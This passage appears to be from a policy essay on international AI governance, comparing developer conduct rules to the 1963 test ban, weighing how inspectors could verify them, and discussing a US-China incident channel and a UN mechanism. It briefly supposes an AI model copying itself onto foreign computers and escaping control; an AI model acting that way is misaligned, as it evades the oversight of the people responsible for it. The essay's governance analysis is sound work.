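Building a model is also a form of conduct, so governments could write rules about how developers do it. The test ban of 1963 is a precedent because it restricted an activity that states needed to develop new warheads. A rule on AI might require developers, before any harm occurs, to guard a model's weights, to test the model before their own staff rely on it, or to have a person approve each major change that the model proposes to its successor.

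But such rules would be harder to verify than a ban on attacks, because the victim of an attack notices and complains. A breach inside a developer's own data centre has no outside victim at first, so inspectors would need access to the site, reliable records from the chips, or an employee willing to talk. This again raises the question of what a host would let inspectors see. That question did not arise under the 1963 treaty because other states could detect nuclear explosions from far away, but AI training runs are becoming harder to spot as training methods improve.

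Conduct rules might help more with accidents that threaten both sides. If an American model copied itself onto computers in China, both governments would probably want to stop it, and the incident channel agreed in September could save hours. Using the channel would require no inspection, but an official would have to be willing to call a rival and admit a failure, possibly before anyone else knew about it. The published wording does not define an incident, so the two governments could also disagree about whether to call when a model had escaped but done no damage.

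The Global Mechanism may give other countries a say in such definitions. Its chair, from El Salvador, also co-chairs the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Mechanism's two working groups, on cyber threats and on helping countries improve their defences, are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.
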